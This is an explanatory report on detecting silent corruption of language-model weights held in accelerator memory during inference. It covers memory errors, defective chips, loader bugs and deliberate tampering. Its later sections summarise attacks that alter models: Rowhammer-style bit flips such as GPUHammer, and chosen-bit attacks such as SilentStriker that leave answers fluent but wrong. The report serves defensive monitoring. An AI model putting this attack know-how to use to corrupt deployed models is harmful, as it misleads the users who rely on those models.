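# Detecting silent corruption of AI model weights in memory during inference

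## How weights are held in memory during inference and what can change them

A large language model is, for most practical purposes, a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then determine what the model computes. Running the trained model to produce answers is called inference, and the weights should not change during it. The machine runs the model from a copy of the weights in the memory of one or more accelerators (GPUs or similar chips built for this kind of arithmetic), not from the file in which the developer saved them. A busy service runs many of these copies at once, and each running copy is called a replica.

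The copy of the weights in memory can change through a bit flip, in which a stored 0 becomes a 1, or the reverse, without an intended write. Software can also load the wrong numbers, and a person with enough access can replace the right ones. In each case, the replica differs from the model its developers tested, but it may still produce fluent answers. When a wrong value raises no error signal, engineers call it silent data corruption.

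### From the signed file to the copy in memory

A trained model is saved as a checkpoint, a set of files that hold the weights and describe the model's structure. The publisher can sign these files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format, which lists every file in the bundle with its cryptographic hash (a short digest that changes if any byte of the file changes) and has one digital signature over the whole list. A recipient recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog this way since March 2025.

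The accelerator often reads different bytes from those in the signed file, because the weights are converted first. *AdNanny* (2026) describes one such conversion for an advertising language model. A script takes the pieces that the model was split into for training, merges them by layer, and writes a single checkpoint for serving in one of two compact number formats. Serving software may then quantize the weights, rounding them to a coarser format to save memory, and rearrange them to suit the accelerator's routines.

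Large models must also be split, usually by tensor parallelism, in which the software cuts each large weight matrix into parts and gives one part to each accelerator. In the serving system of *DeepServe* (2025), each process loads only the part it needs. In *RTP-LLM* (2026), an inference engine from Alibaba, each GPU reads its own part and passes on what it has read while it reads more. A model with 235 billion parameters loads in 33 to 37 seconds this way.

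*FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that the checkpoint of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, takes 805 GB on disk but 868 GB in memory when spread over four GPUs, or 217 GB on each. The weights take more space in memory because every GPU holds its own copy of some of them, and because the GPU's routines expect a less compact layout than the one on disk. A hash of the file therefore cannot be checked directly against the weights in memory.

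Weights load quickly. In *Breaking the Ice*, Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang (2026) timed loading in vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine. vLLM first builds an empty model structure, which takes about a tenth of a second, and then transfers the weights from the checkpoint files to GPU memory. The transfer time grows in proportion to the size of the weights. A model with 1.8 billion parameters at two bytes each needs 3.6 GB. A model with 16 billion parameters loaded in under five seconds when its files were already in the machine's main memory.

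After loading the weights, the server has no reason to open the file again. Zhu and colleagues list the occasions when weights are loaded: a first deployment, a return from idleness, the addition of replicas when traffic rises, and recovery from a failure. None of these occurs during steady serving, so one copy can stay in memory for weeks. The accelerator reads from that copy for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that the model generates. A dense model uses practically all its weights for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a token passes through only a few. A wrong weight in one expert therefore has no effect until some token reaches that expert. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, write that corrupted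 weights affect every inference uniformly, which holds for a dense model but is too strong for a mixture of experts.

A new replica's weights can come from a GPU that already holds them instead of from the file. Zhu and colleagues' system can copy them to GPUs in other machines in a chain, with each machine reading from the one before it, and it fills a whole set of replicas in about a third of a second. But a wrong weight in the first copy would pass to every replica down the chain, so comparing the replicas would not reveal it.

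### Why a valid signature does not cover the running copy

A signature check examines files before the weights are in use. In *BADENGRAM*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that compares a checkpoint with a manifest signed by the publisher, and it rejected a checkpoint in which they had altered a small share of the weights. If a bit flips in accelerator memory an hour after loading, however, the file on disk is still intact, so the same check would still pass. *Sentry* (2025) moves the hashing onto the GPU, much closer to the copy used for inference, but a hash taken at load time cannot show whether the weights changed afterwards.

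After weights are loaded into ordinary GPU memory, nothing makes them read-only. Yamamoto and Matsuura describe much the same situation for the intermediate results that vLLM keeps in GPU memory for reuse. They point out that these blocks are immutable only by convention, since the engine does not overwrite them but neither the hardware nor the operating system prevents a write.

### What one flipped bit does to a number

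How much a flip matters depends first on which bit it is. Many models store their weights in bf16, a format of 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for an exponent and seven for a fraction. If s is the sign bit, e the stored exponent (0 to 255) and f the fraction bits read as a whole number (0 to 127), an ordinary bf16 value is

(−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ⁻¹²⁷ × (1 + f/128).

A weight of 2⁻⁶, or 0.015625, has an exponent field of 121 (01111001 in binary) and a fraction field of zero. Flipping the top exponent bit changes the exponent field to 249 and the weight to 2²⁴⁹⁻¹²⁷ = 2¹²². If only the lowest fraction bit flips, the weight grows by one part in 128.

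| Bit that flips | Weight afterwards | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.015625 | sign reversed |
| Top exponent bit (0 to 1) | 2¹²², about 5.3 × 10³⁶ | multiplied by 2¹²⁸ |
| Next exponent bit (1 to 0) | 2⁻⁷⁰, about 8.5 × 10⁻²² | divided by 2⁶⁴ |
| Lowest exponent bit (1 to 0) | 0.0078125 | halved |
| Top fraction bit (0 to 1) | 0.0234375 | up by 50% |
| Lowest fraction bit (0 to 1) | about 0.015747 | up by 0.8% |

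*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule. If the exponent bits are numbered from zero, starting with the lowest, flipping bit p from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 2 to the power 2ᵖ, and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the value by the same factor. An upward flip can therefore make a weight enormously larger, while a downward flip can at worst shrink it to nearly zero. Flipping one fraction bit changes the value by at most half its size, and flipping all seven changes it by less than its full size.

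This asymmetry is bad for neural networks because any weight smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in its top exponent bit, so a flip there can only raise the exponent. Ko and colleagues give the example of 0.5, which becomes 2¹²⁷. For a weight between 1 and 2, the flip fills the exponent field with ones, a pattern that bf16 reserves for infinity and "not a number", the marker of an undefined result.

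Bit flips affect integer weights differently from floating-point weights. In int8, a common format for quantized models, each weight is a whole number from −128 to 127, which the software multiplies by a scale to approximate the original weight. The top bit counts for −128. The number 5 is 00000101, so flipping its top bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123, while flipping its lowest bit gives 4. If the scale is 0.003, the top-bit flip turns a weight of 0.015 into −0.369. That is a large error for one weight, but no single flip in an int8 value can move the weight by more than 128 steps or make it infinite. A flip in a scale can do more damage, because scales are usually floating-point numbers and each one serves many weights, so one bad flip can distort a whole group.

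### Four causes

Random memory errors are the most familiar cause of changes to stored weights. Data-centre accelerators mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. Each cell stores its bit as a small electric charge that a disturbance can change. *Making Strong Error-Correcting Codes Work Effectively for HBM in AI Inference* (2025) distinguishes independent single-bit flips from correlated faults, such as a short burst within a few bytes or a defect along a whole row or column, and calls correlated faults common in practice. The memory's periodic refresh renews whatever charge is in the cell, so an uncorrected flip lasts until something writes to the cell, normally when the weights are next loaded. A defective row remains after the reload and damages the new copy if that copy is stored in the same place.

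Most data-centre accelerators carry error-correcting codes, extra bits that let the hardware repair or report small numbers of bit flips. Ko and colleagues cite Meta's training run on 16,384 H100 GPUs, where errors that the hardware could not correct interrupted the job 72 times in 54 days, or once every 18 hours on average. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two and a half years of logs from Delta, a computing system at the University of Illinois, and found GPU memory over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU hardware. These findings are compatible because a component can fail less often than other components and still fail daily in a large enough fleet. Both count only errors that the hardware reported, so neither gives a rate of silent corruption. Even reported errors can go uncorrected for some time. One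 memory error on Delta persisted for 17 days during a testing period because no monitoring was in place to prompt a reset.

A defective chip can compute wrong answers even when every stored weight is correct. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) traces such faults to manufacturing flaws in the silicon, ageing circuits, and aggressive voltage and frequency settings; an affected machine may err consistently, or only occasionally under heavy load. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) imitated these faults in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* by altering the results of the GPU's matrix-multiply instructions rather than the contents of memory. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) reports that, during inference, flips in the top eight bits of an accumulator, where the chip builds up a running sum, changed a medical model's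 text output in 84.9% of trials, with its weights untouched. Comparing the weights with a trusted record would not detect such a fault, and reloading them would not fix it, because the fault is in the chip. A defective chip can also corrupt the stored weights if it quantizes them while loading.

Loading and software errors can corrupt weights without flipping a bit. The conversion script of *AdNanny* renames parameters and assigns ranges of 256 experts to different accelerators. FlashBoot places every block of weights at a set offset in one large region of memory. A mistake in this kind of bookkeeping would put well-formed numbers in the wrong place or pair the right integers with the wrong scale. A stray write by other code on the same accelerator could do similar damage later. In each case, the stored weights stay wrong at least until they are reloaded. Reloading repairs the damage from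 a stray write, but a faulty loader will repeat its error each time. A faulty conversion gives every replica the same wrong weights, so comparing replicas doesn't reveal the error.

The last cause is deliberate change, and what an attacker can do depends heavily on their access. A co-tenant, another customer whose programs run on the same accelerator, has no permission to write to the model's memory but may be able to alter it through Rowhammer. This is a physical weakness of memory chips in which very frequent access to one row of cells can drain charge from a neighbouring row until bits there flip. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) gave the first demonstration on a discrete NVIDIA GPU, the A6000, and obtained eight flips. These were in GDDR6, a type of graphics memory, whereas the A100 and H100 use HBM. The attack assumes that error correction is off and that the attacker's data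 share a memory bank with the victim's. A provider can prevent these conditions through configuration or by not sharing accelerators, but they are plausible. Yamamoto and Matsuura note that GPUs with graphics memory commonly leave error correction off by default and let tenants disable it, and that three or more flips within one protected word defeat error correction even when it is on.

An attacker who controls the host, the computer that contains the accelerator, can overwrite any number of chosen weights with chosen values without using Rowhammer, and can also tamper with the monitoring software. With some recent models, the host's own memory is also a target. Fogel and colleagues describe one such model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has a lookup table of about 51 billion parameters that can stay in host memory during inference. Whether the attacker uses Rowhammer or controls the host, the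 stored weight stays wrong until a clean copy is reloaded, after which the attacker can try again.

### What counts as silent, and what counts as degradation

Researchers use "silent" in two senses. Altenbernd and colleagues use it for a hardware fault that the system's detection mechanisms miss. Yamamoto and Matsuura use "silent divergence" for output that changes but still reads well, in contrast to "collapse", where the output becomes incoherent or repetitive. The hardware sense is more useful for a monitor. In this sense, a corruption is silent if no error signal from hardware or software accompanies it. A replica that starts to produce gibberish after an unreported bit flip has therefore suffered silent corruption, even if the problem is obvious to its users.

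Degradation is a fall in the quality of a replica's answers, on a stated task or measure, compared with the same model running on clean weights. A wrong weight does not always cause degradation. *LM-Fix* (2025) examined the few single-bit flips that its own detector had missed, most of them in the least significant bits, and found no meaningful change in perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. Even when a flip changes an answer, the new answer may be just as good. In one trial by Yamamoto and Matsuura, who flipped bits in cached intermediate values rather than in weights, the model's examples of names for an atom changed from hydrogen and helium to hydrogen and oxygen, which are equally valid. An operator may still want to know about a harmless flip, because it can be the first sign of failing memory or of an intruder.

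## Why training often reveals corruption and inference often does not

Developers evaluate a model many times during training, so they would probably notice if its weights became corrupted, although a good deal of corruption escapes the usual signals. Once the model is in service, nobody scores most of its answers, and the same corruption could last for weeks. Detection is easier in one respect after deployment, because the weights are never supposed to change.

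Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the model reads a batch of text and predicts each next token. The software scores the predictions with a number called the loss, which falls as the model gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. In the backward pass, the software computes the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. An optimizer then uses the gradient to update the weights, and the next step starts from the updated weights.

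Most studies of corruption in training examine wrong arithmetic rather than bit flips in stored weights. The two are hard to separate in training, because a wrong gradient produces wrong weights at the next update. Still, these studies give only indirect evidence of how often developers would notice a bit flip in a stored weight.

### Signals that developers can watch during training

A large error can make the loss spike. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) describes a training job at ByteDance whose loss spiked for no obvious reason. Engineers ran the job ten times from the same checkpoint, and the loss spiked in six of the runs, at different steps, while other runs went normally. A software bug would usually cause a spike at the same step each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware. They took the affected machines offline and confirmed that one GPU was defective.

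Smaller errors are much harder to see in the loss. When Zheng and colleagues changed 10% of a model's intermediate values by 1% or 10%, the loss at first differed from that of an unaltered run by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. On defective GPUs, wrong intermediate values appeared well before the loss changed, so a developer who sees a spike can't assume that the steps just before it were free of errors.

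Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, measured how real hardware defects affect the loss. They paired each of 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn after stress tests with a healthy machine, and trained identical models on both. Their software made any two healthy machines produce identical numbers, so every difference came from the defect. During pretraining, the long phase in which a model learns from general text, the loss on all 15 machines was nearly identical to the healthy loss, but the weights drifted away from the healthy weights. One machine produced no difference for 450 steps and then drifted quickly.

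The same machines did worse at fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further for a narrower task. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on six sets of multiple-choice questions, and the loss spiked on several machines. It usually came back down, and the final model was about as good as the one from the healthy machine. On one machine, the loss spiked near the end of training on CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension test, and the finished model scored zero, compared with 90.79% for the model from the healthy machine.

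Developers also watch the gradient norm, which measures the overall size of the gradient. In deliberately severe tests, Altenbernd and colleagues flipped chosen bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training a model with 60 million parameters. The norm normally stayed near 2. Some faults in the backward pass raised it to between 10² and 10¹⁹, or to infinity, while faults in the forward pass did not cause such spikes. On the real defective machines, Ma and colleagues reset the weights after every step to isolate the error from a single step. The largest error was only 5.1% of the size of the true gradient, too small to trigger an alarm set for spikes.

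Most training software also limits the gradient norm, which reduces the damage from a spike. If the norm ‖g‖ exceeds a threshold τ, the software multiplies the gradient g by τ/‖g‖. But if a fault makes the norm infinite, this factor is zero, so the whole gradient becomes zero and the optimizer moves the weights using only the momentum from earlier steps. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that in a large job, one faulty worker could waste the work of thousands of others for that step without stopping the run.

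Results marked as infinity or "not a number" are easier to recognise as errors, and training software commonly responds by skipping the update and reducing the scale at which it computes gradients. *LLM-PRISM* tested this safeguard in simulated training on faulty GPUs. The safeguard turned many runs that would have failed into runs that spiked and recovered, but it could do little about errors that produced valid but wrong numbers. In FP16, a 16-bit format with a narrower range than bf16, some completed runs ended with perplexity up to about 600% above the fault-free level, and such extreme cases remained with the safeguard on.

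Large data-parallel training jobs provide another check because every worker holds a copy of the same weights. Each worker processes different text, but the workers average their gradients and apply the same update, so their weights should still match bit for bit. Comparing checksums of the copies would reveal a bit flip in one worker's weights, which makes this the most direct check for corrupted memory during training. But Altenbernd and colleagues note that it does not catch an error that arises during the forward or backward pass. The wrong gradient enters the average, and every worker ends up with the same wrong weights.

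Evaluating saved checkpoints would have caught the fine-tuned model that scored zero, but it would have been little use for the rest. On CosmosQA, the models from the other 14 defective machines scored between 89.74% and 90.79%. Ma and colleagues trained a second model on healthy hardware with the training examples in a different order, and it scored 89.50%, lower than any of the 14. A developer could not have picked out the affected models from these scores. The affected models were probably no worse in any useful sense, since their answers differed from the first healthy model's no more than the second healthy model's did.

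### Replaying a step

The most conclusive test in training is to run a computation again and see whether the result changes. Altenbernd and colleagues used a cheap alarm to decide when to do this. At each step t they measured R, the typical size of the weight changes in whichever group of weights changed most. They flagged the step if

ΔR > μ / (α√ΔG),

where ΔR is the change in R since the previous step, μ is the average such change during the early warm-up period, ΔG is any increase in the gradient norm, and α sets the sensitivity. An infinite or invalid gradient norm also triggered the alarm. The software then recomputed the flagged step.

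They tested this on models of three sizes for 10,000 steps. A fault occurred about every 100 steps and lasted one to five steps. The final losses were as follows.

| Model size (parameters) | No faults | Faults, no recomputation | Faults, flagged steps recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

The alarm slowed training by roughly 1%, while each undetected fault set training back about 30 to 40 steps. This result is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable because the experiment introduced faults only in the two operations where they did most harm and switched them off during recomputation. The alarm also has to balance missed faults against false alarms, since weights change by varying amounts from step to step even in a healthy model.

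Replay works only if healthy hardware gives the same result every time. With ordinary training software, results often differ between runs because the order in which a GPU adds numbers can vary, and rounding makes the sum depend on the order. Zheng and colleagues removed this variation at ByteDance. Step time changed by less than 0.01%, and the time engineers spent debugging fell by 70%. Their system, SDCHunter, which has dealt with 40 incidents, splits a suspect job into two copies that process identical text and compares hashes of their intermediate results.

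Even an exact replay may miss an intermittent fault. Some of the defective GPUs in that study gave a wrong result on every replay of the work that had raised the alarm, while others did so as rarely as once in 100 million replays. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that only one of 50 runs of a small training job went wrong on a GPU known to be faulty.

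### How often ordinary signals were enough

Companies notice some silent corruption during training. Ma and colleagues cite Google's estimate of one such event every week or two while it trained its Gemini models, and Meta's report of six interruptions in 54 days. Neither figure includes undetected corruption.

Lei and colleagues come closest to counting the incidents that cause no visible failure. They ran a detector called AEGIS on ByteDance's training jobs over 35 million GPU-hours and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three incidents caused a visible failure, such as an invalid loss, so ordinary monitoring would have caught about one in six at the time. The true proportion could be lower, because AEGIS doesn't check every operation and other tests found a faulty GPU that it had missed.

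AEGIS relies mainly on recomputation that is specific to training. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results during the forward pass and computes them again during the backward pass. AEGIS takes a short fingerprint of each version, and the two fingerprints should match exactly. This check found 12 of the 18 incidents. Checks on the arithmetic and comparisons between workers found the other six. The whole system slowed training by 0.86%.

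In one case, the corruption occurred in memory rather than in arithmetic. A GPU saved an intermediate value in its HBM during the forward pass, and one bit had changed when the GPU read the value back in the backward pass. The error-correcting code reported no error. The value was not a weight, but weights are stored in the same kind of memory. Zheng and colleagues, also at ByteDance, concluded that memory was not the source in the incidents they examined. Lei and colleagues found a memory fault in one of the eight faulty machines they examined closely, so memory faults seem to cause a minority of cases.

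Zheng and colleagues' collection of 23 defective GPUs seems to give more support to the idea that training reveals corruption. Thirteen were found during live training, through crashes, invalid losses or other odd behaviour, and the other ten failed offline tests that used real training workloads. But the collection includes only GPUs whose defects were detected, so it shows the forms that detected corruption takes and provides little evidence of how much was missed.

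Visible failures can also mislead engineers about the cause. In one reported case, a GPU miscounted how many tokens should go to each expert in a mixture-of-experts model. The program crashed several operations later, at a correct line of code, with a message about mismatched array sizes. Engineers facing such errors often spent days or weeks looking for a software bug before they considered the hardware.

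### Errors that training absorbs or builds in

Hardware faults can alter a model's weights during training even when the loss looks normal. *LLM-PRISM* simulated lasting defects in an H100 GPU, recorded the errors they produced, and reproduced those errors in 7,664 complete training runs of GPT-2 models with 124 million and 355 million parameters. Depending on the number format and model size, between 57% and 76% of runs ended within 1% of the fault-free perplexity. In some of these runs, the loss stayed so close to the fault-free curve that a developer would have seen nothing wrong, while the weights moved steadily away from the fault-free weights.

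Faults during training sometimes left a model less accurate than a fault-free one even though its perplexity was close to normal. The researchers found this when they tested the larger model on the Children's Book Test, which asks for a missing word in a passage, and on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to. It happened both to models that had drifted gradually and to models whose loss had spiked and recovered. These results are the most direct evidence against relying on the loss. An evaluation of the right ability could catch such a model, but only if the developer knew what score to expect. A company that trains a large model once has no fault-free run to compare it with, as the researchers did.

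Drift in the weights is weak evidence of harm by itself. Ma and colleagues found that the weights drifted from the healthy ones at similar rates on most machines, although the machines' error rates differed widely. They suggest that a small error only starts the divergence, and the normal dynamics of training then increase it. Many of the resulting models are equally good.

Whether anyone notices a fault also depends on which component it hits. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested faults in each main part of one layer separately, using two models with 124 million and 135 million parameters. In each test, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 intermediate values at 1% of training steps. Among faults in the forward pass, those in the queries and keys, the numbers a model uses to decide which earlier tokens matter for the current one, did the most lasting damage but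 barely moved the loss when they occurred. Faults in most other parts of the forward pass caused a larger jump in the loss that later faded.

An alarm on the loss would therefore tend to miss the forward-pass faults with the longest effects. It is less clear how serious those effects were, because Xia and colleagues compared them with the variation between clean runs of one model, whose final losses differed by less than 0.0005. A fault could exceed that variation and still do little practical harm. Altenbernd and colleagues, who injected faults differently, found that errors in the forward pass had little influence on later training. They did see enormous values in one operation that appeared to compare queries with keys, which suggests that a monitor inside the model could catch some errors that the loss does not show.

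Training can often recover from rare errors. When Altenbernd and colleagues injected a particular fault at every step, the loss after 1,000 steps was 7.38, compared with 4.30 without faults. When they injected it at one step in a hundred, the loss was 4.33, and at one in a thousand it matched the fault-free loss of 4.30. *LLM-PRISM* likewise found no measurable effect on perplexity when the fault appeared in 1% of steps or fewer.

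Training may also correct or absorb a flipped bit in a stored weight. In many training systems, the optimizer keeps a more precise master copy of the weights and rewrites the working copy from it after each update, so a flip in the working copy lasts only one step. A flip in the master copy lasts longer, but later updates may move the weight back towards a useful value or adjust other weights to compensate for the error. If other weights adjust, the error becomes part of the model. The next checkpoint contains its effects, and a signature on the finished file covers them too.

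This kind of error is less troubling than it sounds for the operator of a deployed model, because the developer's final evaluations ran on the weights that contain it. Those evaluations don't measure the effect of a weight that changes afterwards.

### What is missing in service

During training, the software can score every prediction because the text already contains the next token. A user's question comes without a correct answer, so the software can't compute a loss during inference. Inference also has no backward pass, so it produces no gradient and does not repeat the forward computations in the way that let AEGIS find most of its incidents.

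Most real requests, such as summarising a report or drafting a letter, have many acceptable answers. Questions with known answers make up a tiny part of the traffic unless operators send them on purpose. A changed answer is also poor evidence of a changed weight, because models usually choose each token at random from the likely candidates, so two healthy replicas can answer the same question differently. Even with that randomness switched off, small rounding differences can lead to a different token, after which the rest of the answer may diverge.

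Spreading traffic across many replicas makes a corrupt one even harder to detect. If one replica in a hundred is corrupt, averages over the whole service will barely change. A user who gets a strange answer and tries again will probably reach a healthy replica, so the failure will look like a chance error.

The evaluations that a model passes before release usually run on a different copy from the one deployed, and hardware that was sound then may later develop faults. Of the silent faults that Zheng and colleagues tracked, only 25% appeared in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared about a year after it. Amazon's *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* also describes healthy machines that start producing silent errors as they age, and notes that finding an affected machine usually takes extensive diagnostics.

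In a July 2025 account of how Meta keeps its AI hardware reliable, the company's engineers warned that silent errors in inference can reach thousands of users because of the scale of the service, and can distort recommendations and the output of language models. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish how often this happens. NVIDIA's *Silent Errors in Large Scale LLM Training*, a summary of a conference talk, calls the effect of such errors on both training and inference "poorly understood".

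Inference also lacks the weight updates that, in training, can move a wrong weight back or adjust the rest of the model around it. The finding that training recovers from rare faults is therefore not evidence that a deployed model will tolerate a flipped bit, which acts more like a fault that occurs at every step.

Some of this difference is due to habit rather than necessity. A serving system can check for invalid numbers just as a training system does. Xia and colleagues measure how much each part of a layer enlarges or shrinks the values passing through it, and compare the results across workers. That test needs only the forward pass, so an operator could try something similar across replicas. An operator can also run evaluations on live replicas, or replay a request with fixed settings. But the operator has to decide to collect this evidence, whereas training always produces a loss and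 a gradient.

### What fixed weights make possible

Operators have one large advantage over developers, which is that they know exactly what the weights should be. In training, each step produces new weights from the old ones:

new weights = old weights + update.

The only way to find the correct update is to carry out the training step without error, so an exact check of the new weights takes about as much computation as the step itself. Checks that take less computation, such as the one Altenbernd and colleagues built, rely on an estimate of how large a normal change might be.

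Model weights should not change during inference, so a hash taken just after a correct load remains valid until someone deliberately changes the model. The operator can compare later hashes with it without choosing a threshold, judging the quality of an answer or knowing which component the fault hit. The comparison detects even small flips that barely affect an answer.

This advantage applies only to the stored weights, but most of the confirmed faults in the two ByteDance studies were in the GPU's arithmetic. The comparison also needs a correct reference, because a hash taken after a faulty conversion would match the wrong weights.

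Training readily exposes corruption that makes the loss spike, produces invalid numbers or crashes the job, but developers need fingerprints or replays to find much of the rest. A deployed model shows fewer signs by default, so a wrong weight that leaves its answers fluent can remain until the next reload. None of these studies measured how often that happens. But an operator can tell for certain whether the stored weights have changed by checking them against a good reference, which a developer in the middle of training usually can't do without repeating the work.

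## Which changes do harm, and what a monitor must therefore catch

Most bit flips in a model's weights do no noticeable harm, but a single flip in the wrong place can ruin nearly every answer. The number of flipped bits is therefore a poor predictor of the damage. Before choosing checks, an operator has to know what harmful changes look like and decide which ones the monitor must catch.

### Why the choice of bits matters more than the number

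In *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), Rakin, He and Fan compared random bit flips with chosen ones in ResNet-18, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They stored its weights as 8-bit integers, about 93 million bits in all. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points. Flipping 13 chosen bits lowered it from 69.8% to 0.1%, the accuracy of random guessing. The random flips did little harm only because the weights were integers. In a floating-point version of the same network, flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly picked weight broke it.

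Language models with bf16 weights are vulnerable to random flips for the same reason. Ko and colleagues flipped random bits in weights and intermediate values, with 100 trials at each error rate. Llama-3.1-8B became noticeably worse when one bit in 10 billion flipped, and at one in a billion its performance fell to chance level in every trial. The model's weights contain about 128 billion bits, so these rates correspond to roughly 13 and 128 flipped weight bits. One bf16 bit in 16 is the top exponent bit, so on average 0.8 and 8 of these flips would hit a top exponent bit. The model therefore collapsed at about the rate one would expect if flips in the top exponent bit caused most of the damage.

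Much of the apparent difference in fragility between language models and image classifiers comes from the size of the models. Ko and colleagues conclude that language models can be much more fragile, since ResNet-50, an image classifier, was unaffected at one flip per billion bits. But ResNet-50 has only about 26 million weights, so only about a third of the trials at that rate would have included a flipped weight. At a rate 100 times higher, or about 40 flips in the weights, most runs of ResNet-50 failed too.

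Integer weights tolerate far more random damage, though not reliably. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, flipped random bits in OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights, at a rate of roughly 200,000 flips per trial. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most of the 500 trials, but it rose above 100 in 26 trials and reached 6,442 in the worst. Liu and Chen analyzed some of the failed trials and found single flips that were enough to cause the collapse.

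Those flips were in weights that multiply one unusually large intermediate value. If a weight changes by Δw and the value it multiplies is x, the result changes by x·Δw. Most values at that point in the model lay between −0.2 and 0.2, but this one reached about 6, so the same error in a weight changed the result about 30 times as much or more.

### What one flip does to a language model

Huang, Di and Li (2026) measured the average effect of a single bit flip during inference in *Not All Errors Are Equal*. They used fault injection, which means deliberately changing bits or computed values in a test system. They tested three models on 13 tasks. The models had about 4 to 8.5 billion parameters and ran in a 16-bit floating-point format. Each test question had ten trials, with one random flip per trial.

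A flip in a weight, present from the start of the request, lowered average accuracy by 0.5 to 1.9 points on the nine multiple-choice tasks, by 1.7 to 1.9 points on two sets of maths problems and one coding test, and by 4.2 points on HumanEval, another coding test. Flips in computed values did less harm on the maths and coding tasks, which are longer, because each affects only one pass through the model, while a wrong weight affects every later token.

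These averages combine very uneven effects. When Huang and colleagues flipped the top exponent bit of a computed value, one model's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from 84% to 62.8%. Flips in any other position left it above 80%. The same model's average accuracy over all 13 tasks was 65.5% with no flip, 64.0% with one flipped bit in a weight, and 61.9% with two in the same weight. The second flip slightly more than doubled the loss, which is consistent with each flip having a small chance of doing serious harm.

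The harm also depends on which component is corrupted. In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) injected random bit flips into separate parts of three models as the models solved maths problems. Errors in the attention and feed-forward layers, which do most of the computation, produced gibberish at lower error rates than errors in the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into numbers. This may be partly because feed-forward layers usually contain over 60% of the parameters, so the same error rate puts more flips there.

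A wrong weight can do less damage in a mixture-of-experts model than in a dense one. In Huang and colleagues' tests, it lowered a mixture-of-experts model's score on ARC, a set of science questions, by 0.7 points, compared with 1.4 points for a smaller dense model from the same family. Only 20% to 30% of the experts were active in these tests. The router, which chooses the experts, is a weak point because one error in it can send tokens to the wrong experts, but it holds less than 0.1% of the weights.

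Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, compared flipping 15 chosen bits with flipping 15 random ones in compressed models. The random flips caused only isolated fluctuations. Flipping some of the chosen bits mainly caused factual errors, and flipping others weakened reasoning. The most damaging group left average accuracy at 5.2%, compared with 57.3% after random flips. The exact figures deserve little weight because the paper gives few details of its method and refers to units of 500 flips without explaining how they relate to single flips.

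*Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on single flips. The researchers took five lists of 64 bits that earlier methods had marked as likely to be harmful, and tested each bit alone on three models. On Gemma-2-2B, four of the lists contained no bit that reduced the model's accuracy by a tenth or more. On Mistral-7B, 62 of the 64 bits on one list reduced it by at least half. Even bits chosen to do harm often do little, and results from one model are a poor guide to another.

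### Answers that stay fluent but become wrong

Gibberish attracts attention quickly, but a model that writes normally and gets the facts wrong is harder for a monitor to catch. *SilentStriker* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) showed that flipping a small number of chosen bits can come close to producing this effect. The paper tested five models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and compared the results with those of an earlier attack that produces gibberish. The figures below are for an 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 50 flipped bits.

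| Measure | Clean model | Xu and colleagues' flips | Earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on maths problems (GSM8K) | 65.7% | 7.6% | 0% |
| Accuracy on general knowledge (TriviaQA) | 74.8% | 12.6% | 0% |
| Naturalness of the maths answers (0 to 100) | 66.0 | 63.0 | 0 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 19.5 | 60.4 | about 550,000 |

The naturalness scores make the altered model look more normal than it was. Another language model, GPT-4o, gave the scores and was told to ignore factual errors, faulty logic and incoherence. Even meaningless text could score between 60 and 80. Xu and colleagues asked the altered model for the tallest mountain in the world, and it named Mauna Kea, which a user could take for an ordinary mistake. But when they asked for the boiling point of water, it replied that it was looking for a simple answer itself, which few users would overlook.

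Perplexity on a fixed text tripled, so regular tests on that text would have revealed the change even if users had noticed nothing. Accuracy also fell so much that a few maths problems with known answers would probably have been enough to detect it.

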